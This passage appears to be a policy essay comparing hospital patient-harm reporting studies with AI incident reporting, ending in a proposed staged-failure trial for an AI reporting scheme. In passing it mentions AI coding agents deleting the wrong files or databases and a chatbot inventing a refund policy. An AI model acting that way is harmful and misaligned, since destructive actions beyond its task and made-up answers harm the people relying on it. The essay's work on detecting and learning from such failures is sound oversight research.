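The American study from 2012 was broader. It started with the records of 780 Medicare patients (mostly people over 65) who left hospital in October 2008. An initial screening found 420 cases with signs of possible harm, and physicians who reviewed them identified 302 harmful events. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured these events, and got answers about 293. The systems had captured 40 of those, or 14%, although all the hospitals had one. Staff had reported two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability.

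Not all of these events are mistakes, since a patient can suffer a known side effect of good treatment. The hospitals may also have failed to find some old reports, or preferred not to hand them over. So 14% is not the share of errors that staff reported, and the true share may be higher. But many reports would have to be missing for the true share to be good.

The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged ten years later. Hospitals missed 49% of harm events, and for another 16% it was unclear whether they had captured them, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). That leaves about 35% that hospitals captured, which is less than the title of the HHS Office of Inspector General's report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, could suggest.

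| | England, 2004 | United States, 2008 | United States, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,006 admissions, one hospital | 780 Medicare patients | 770 Medicare patients |
| Events checked | 324, some of them harmless | 293, all harmful | 266, all harmful |
| Events captured | 54 (17%) | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |

The rise from 14% to 35% may mean that hospitals became much better at finding harm, without their staff becoming any more likely to report it. The later study also counted events captured by "other surveillance systems". Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. An AI company might likewise learn more by searching its logs than by asking employees to report more incidents.

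Fear of punishment explains less of the gap than one might expect. In the 2012 study, administrators thought staff had not seen 62% of all the harmful events as something to report. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators the office interviewed had a list of events that staff must report. Staff in the American sample reported every fall, which hospitals specifically train them to do, but only one of 17 problems with catheters. AI companies could easily end up with a report for every deleted database and almost none for answers that slowly get worse. A list of concrete examples to report would be an easy remedy.

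Hospitals did not report every harm event even when the law required it. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined the 94 events that hospitals knew about. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside body, and they reported five. Two of the events they did not report to the states contributed to patients' deaths. The office thinks confusion about the rules was partly responsible. For example, one hospital wrongly believed that a patient had arrived with an infection that developed during the stay. The criteria in the AI laws described earlier are at least as hard to apply, so regulators should not assume that companies will report every incident they find.

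### Too many reports, too little investigation

Hospitals may capture an event without learning from it. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy or practice after five. In the later study, 48 of the captured events had enough information to follow up. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these and made improvements after 11.

Staff notice when their reports change nothing. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* describes a survey in which 52 healthcare workers listed shortcomings in how their employers handled reports. The most common complaint was that reports rarely led to concrete change. Blame and fear of the consequences came up less than half as often.

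Carl Macrae, a psychologist at Oxford, concludes that hospitals "collect too much and do too little." He thinks they copied the wrong part of aviation's system. Airlines had investigated accidents systematically for decades before they began to collect large numbers of reports. Hospitals had no such tradition, so they built the databases without the investigators.

Macrae illustrates this with patient falls, which made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in England's national system. Hospitals already know that patients fall, and they could count falls more accurately in other ways. Many reports of the same kind of fall suggest that staff report reliably but that the hospital isn't learning from what they report. He would rather have reports focus on serious, unusual or surprising events, with an independent team to investigate them and managers who have to account for the improvements.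 Reports can be short, because they only need to start an inquiry and early details are often wrong.

This argument also challenges the hospital studies, at least for common events. If reports exist to start investigations and not to measure harm, a low capture rate may not matter much, since one good report can reveal a problem that affects a thousand patients. But the argument is a poor defence of a system that picked up two of the 18 most serious events, because those are the events Macrae wants people to investigate.

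The replies to Macrae mostly disagree about the remedy. *Opportunities for incident reporting* (2015), a letter to the same journal, defends large collections of reports, arguing that advanced analysis can uncover the causes of common events and help people choose what to investigate. Macrae accepts that such methods can be useful but thinks that in many hospitals the data distract from making improvements. *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) agrees that reports overwhelm both local and national systems, and suggests concentrating on how each hospital learns from its own reports. Pronovost, in *What to do with healthcare Incident Reporting Systems*, accepts using reports to understand how patients come to harm, but not to measure error rates, compare organisations or track changes over time.

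For AI, the case for large collections is somewhat stronger than it was in 2015. Language models can now read and sort thousands of reports, so a large collection need not overwhelm the people who run it. But they can't supply facts that nobody recorded. Charlotin's list of invented citations has more than 2,000 entries, and most of those involving lawyers don't identify the AI tool. Another thousand entries like these would add much less than a proper investigation of twenty that recorded the prompts, the drafts and who checked what.

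Local learning suits AI less well than it does hospitals. Hospitals differ in their staff and routines, so they need to work out many solutions for themselves. But thousands of companies use the same few AI models, and only a model's developer can fix a flaw in it.

### What happens after an AI incident?

Researchers can't yet check AI incidents against anything like patient records, but they can look at news reports of what happened next. Popchanovska and colleagues did this with the 9,705 entries mentioned earlier. They had a language model, GPT-5-mini, read the first linked article for each entry and extract every action that someone took after the incident. The model then grouped the actions into draft categories.

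The researchers compared these drafts with an existing MIT taxonomy, which organises 831 recommended safety measures from 13 published frameworks. They kept its four categories and added another four for responses that did not fit well:

| From the MIT taxonomy | Added from incidents |
|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Corrections and restrictions, such as switching off a feature |
| Technical and security controls | Legal and regulatory action |
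| Operational processes | Financial and market measures, such as compensation |
| Transparency and accountability | Avoidance and denial |

The model found at least one response in 6,902 articles, or 71%. A different language model then checked the output for 100 articles against the full text. It rated 325 of 375 extracted statements as faithful, and agreed with all 26 cases in which the first model had found no response. Most of the unfaithful statements left out a qualification, such as who had made the claim, so a company's claim to have fixed a problem could be recorded as a fix.

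The 71% counts lawsuits and denials as responses, so it is far above the share of incidents that led to a safer system. For example, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, but the order did not establish whether the airline had repaired the chatbot. The figure could also be too low in some respects, because an incident's first article often appears before anyone has had time to respond, and companies seldom publish the engineering work that prevents a repeat. Popchanovska and colleagues present their taxonomy as a description of public responses and leave it to later research to determine whether those responses work.

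Sidhu and colleagues argue more generally that collecting information about incidents does not by itself produce learning. To see whether anyone has learned, one has to follow particular failures, and the results in the cases described earlier were mixed. Anthropic checked its own tests in response to OpenAI's publication, but Waymo's recall did not keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes.

Recurrence is hard to measure because serious failures are rare. Suppose a company's coding agent deletes the wrong files six times in 2 million sessions and, after a repair, three times in 3 million sessions. The rate has fallen from three per million to one per million, but if the repair had done nothing, chance would still produce a result at least this good about one time in ten. To know whether the repair worked, the company would need to wait for more data or recreate the conditions in which the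 agent used to fail.

### A fair test of a new scheme

A new reporting scheme for AI, such as the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, could be designed from the start so that outsiders can tell whether it works. If 12 companies that use AI agents agreed to join one, a fair test of the scheme could combine four elements.

In a staggered introduction, the organisers draw lots to decide when each of the 12 companies joins, with three starting every six months. Companies still waiting serve as a comparison, which is needed because new models and alarming news stories will affect all 12 in the meantime. Without the lottery, the keenest companies would join first, and they would probably report more failures than the others with or without the scheme.

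An independent team can test a reporting system by staging harmless failures in copies of real systems. An agent might delete a folder of dummy files that it had no reason to touch, or give a support worker a confident wrong answer about a fictional customer. Because the team knows what happened and when, it can measure how many of the failures staff report, how quickly, and how accurately. It keeps a sealed list of the staged failures so that it can remove them from the database later.

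If staff report 10 of 40 planted events, the capture rate is 25%, with an uncertainty range of about 14% to 40%. Staff should know that the tests happen but not when. Knowing this will make some of them more alert, but the effect will be present both before and after a company joins, as long as planting starts at all 12 companies on the first day. The main weakness is that the team can only plant failures it has thought of.

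**Audits of logs against reports.** Auditors search each company's logs for failures, then check whether anyone reported them. If one session in 10,000 contains a reportable failure, they would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen sessions to find one. They could instead copy the English hospital study, using software in place of the nurses to flag sessions with warning signs, such as a deletion followed by an attempt to restore a backup. People would read the flagged sessions closely, and also read a random sample of the rest to estimate how much the software misses. The auditors should not know which events staff have reported until they have finished, so that their findings and the staff's reports form two reasonably independent lists.

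Ninety days after a company says it has fixed something, the team checks that the change is in place and stages the same failure again. It should also publish the status of every promised fix, as the inspector general's office does for its own recommendations. Two federal agencies accepted the office's 2025 advice to agree on definitions of patient harm, but its public tracker still lists that advice as unimplemented.

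The same technique could test whether companies learn from each other, which is the main reason to share reports. After one member reports a failure and the scheme sends out a warning, the team stages that failure at other companies. If members that received the warning catch the failure more often than companies still waiting to join, the warning probably helped. This comparison would have to use less serious failures, because the organisers could not ethically withhold a warning about an urgent danger from companies on the waiting list.

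The organisers should publish their criteria for success before the first company joins. Two sensible criteria would be that the scheme captures a higher share of planted and audited events, and that there are fewer repeat failures for the same amount of use. The total number of reports should not be a criterion, since it could rise or fall in a scheme that works.

Twelve companies are too few to detect small effects, and those that volunteer for this much scrutiny are probably more careful than most. Their lawyers would also worry about auditors creating a written record of unreported failures, so the companies might need a legal privilege like the one for hospitals' safety analyses. A smaller trial would still be worthwhile, even at one company. By planting 40 failures and counting the reports, the company could estimate what share of its failures get reported, which it could not learn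 from years of incident totals.
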